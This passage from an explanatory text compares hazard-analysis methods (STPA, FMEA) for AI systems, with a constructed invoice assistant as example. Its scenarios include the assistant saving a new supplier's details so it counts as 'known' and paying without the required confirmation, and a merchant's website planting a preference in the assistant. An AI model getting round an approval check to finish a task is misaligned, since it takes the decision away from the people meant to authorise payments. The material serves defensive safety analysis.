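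The control structure can include the developer. When training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some tasks that rewarded a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The company now considers this a mistake, but a list of attackers would not have led anyone to question the decision.

Hazards are easier to see after a failure, but there is some evidence that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps find them beforehand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published plan for controlling an untrusted AI system and identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA doesn't consider how likely hazards are, so a team that needs to rank them has to add that step.

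Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA 22, for a combined total of 30. Their detailed matching lists 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found, although their diagram gives nine for STPA. A different person carried out each analysis, so some of the difference may be due to the analyst. Neither analysis found hazards from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input. One of FMEA's hazards, an attacker impersonating a sensor, scored only 15 out of 125 because the analyst gave it the lowest rating for likelihood.

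### Two analyses of the invoice assistant

The actor-first analysis of the invoice assistant, a constructed example, starts from the firm's seven adversaries and the routes open to them. For a loss-first analysis, the owner names three losses: the firm pays money it doesn't owe, a genuine supplier goes unpaid, and a customer's information reaches an outsider. The owner sets the rules, the bookkeeper instructs the assistant, and the assistant sends commands to the payment server. The most important control action is paying a bill.

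| How control fails | Example | Cause with nobody hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No payment when one is due | A new supplier stops deliveries | The bill waits on the confirmation screen while the bookkeeper is on holiday |
| Payment that isn't due | The firm pays for timber it has sent back | Nobody tells the assistant about returns |
| Wrong time or order | The firm pays in full a day before a credit note arrives | The assistant handles each email separately |
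| Payments continue too long | The firm keeps paying to hire a machine it has returned | The memory has no end date for the hire |

Step 4 produces two less obvious scenarios. In one, the timber merchant starts using its own agent, which resends overdue invoices under new numbers. The assistant treats each number as a separate bill and pays twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists such communication failures among the problems that multi-agent systems add. In the other, the bookkeeper tells the assistant to pay every bill before the holiday. One bill is from a new supplier, and paying a new supplier requires confirmation. The assistant saves the supplier's details in its memory, finds them there a moment later and pays without asking.

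| Only the actor-first analysis | Both | Only the loss-first analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The foreman falsely says that the owner has approved a supplier | A wrong account number gets into the memory | A genuine bill goes unpaid over the holiday |
| Denise floods the assistant with attachments after the firm blocks her fraud | | The firm pays for returned timber or a returned machine |
| The merchant's website plants a preference for its oak | | Two agents together cause a double payment |
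| The bookkeeper's partner reads the assistant's messages at home | | The assistant makes a new supplier "known" in order to finish its task |

The counts mean little because the example is constructed, but the reasons for the gaps are clear. When the firm started from actors, it missed the unpaid bill because nobody gains from it. When it started from losses, it missed the merchant's website because it owes every resulting payment, and it missed the partner because it had examined only what the assistant sends out. Starting from losses, the firm also treated Denise's fraud and her flood of attachments as unrelated, since only her grudge connects them.

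After the actor-first analysis, the firm planned to stop the assistant from changing suppliers' account numbers. That lock would still let the assistant make a new supplier "known" and pay it, because doing so changes no existing number. The firm should extend the lock to new entries, which would also stop a stranger who poses as a supplier the firm has never used.

The firm can list accidental threats in the same catalogue, with "none needed" in the adversary column. It should then check whether any of its seven adversaries could take advantage of them. For example, a merchant who notices that renumbered invoices get paid twice may not report it.
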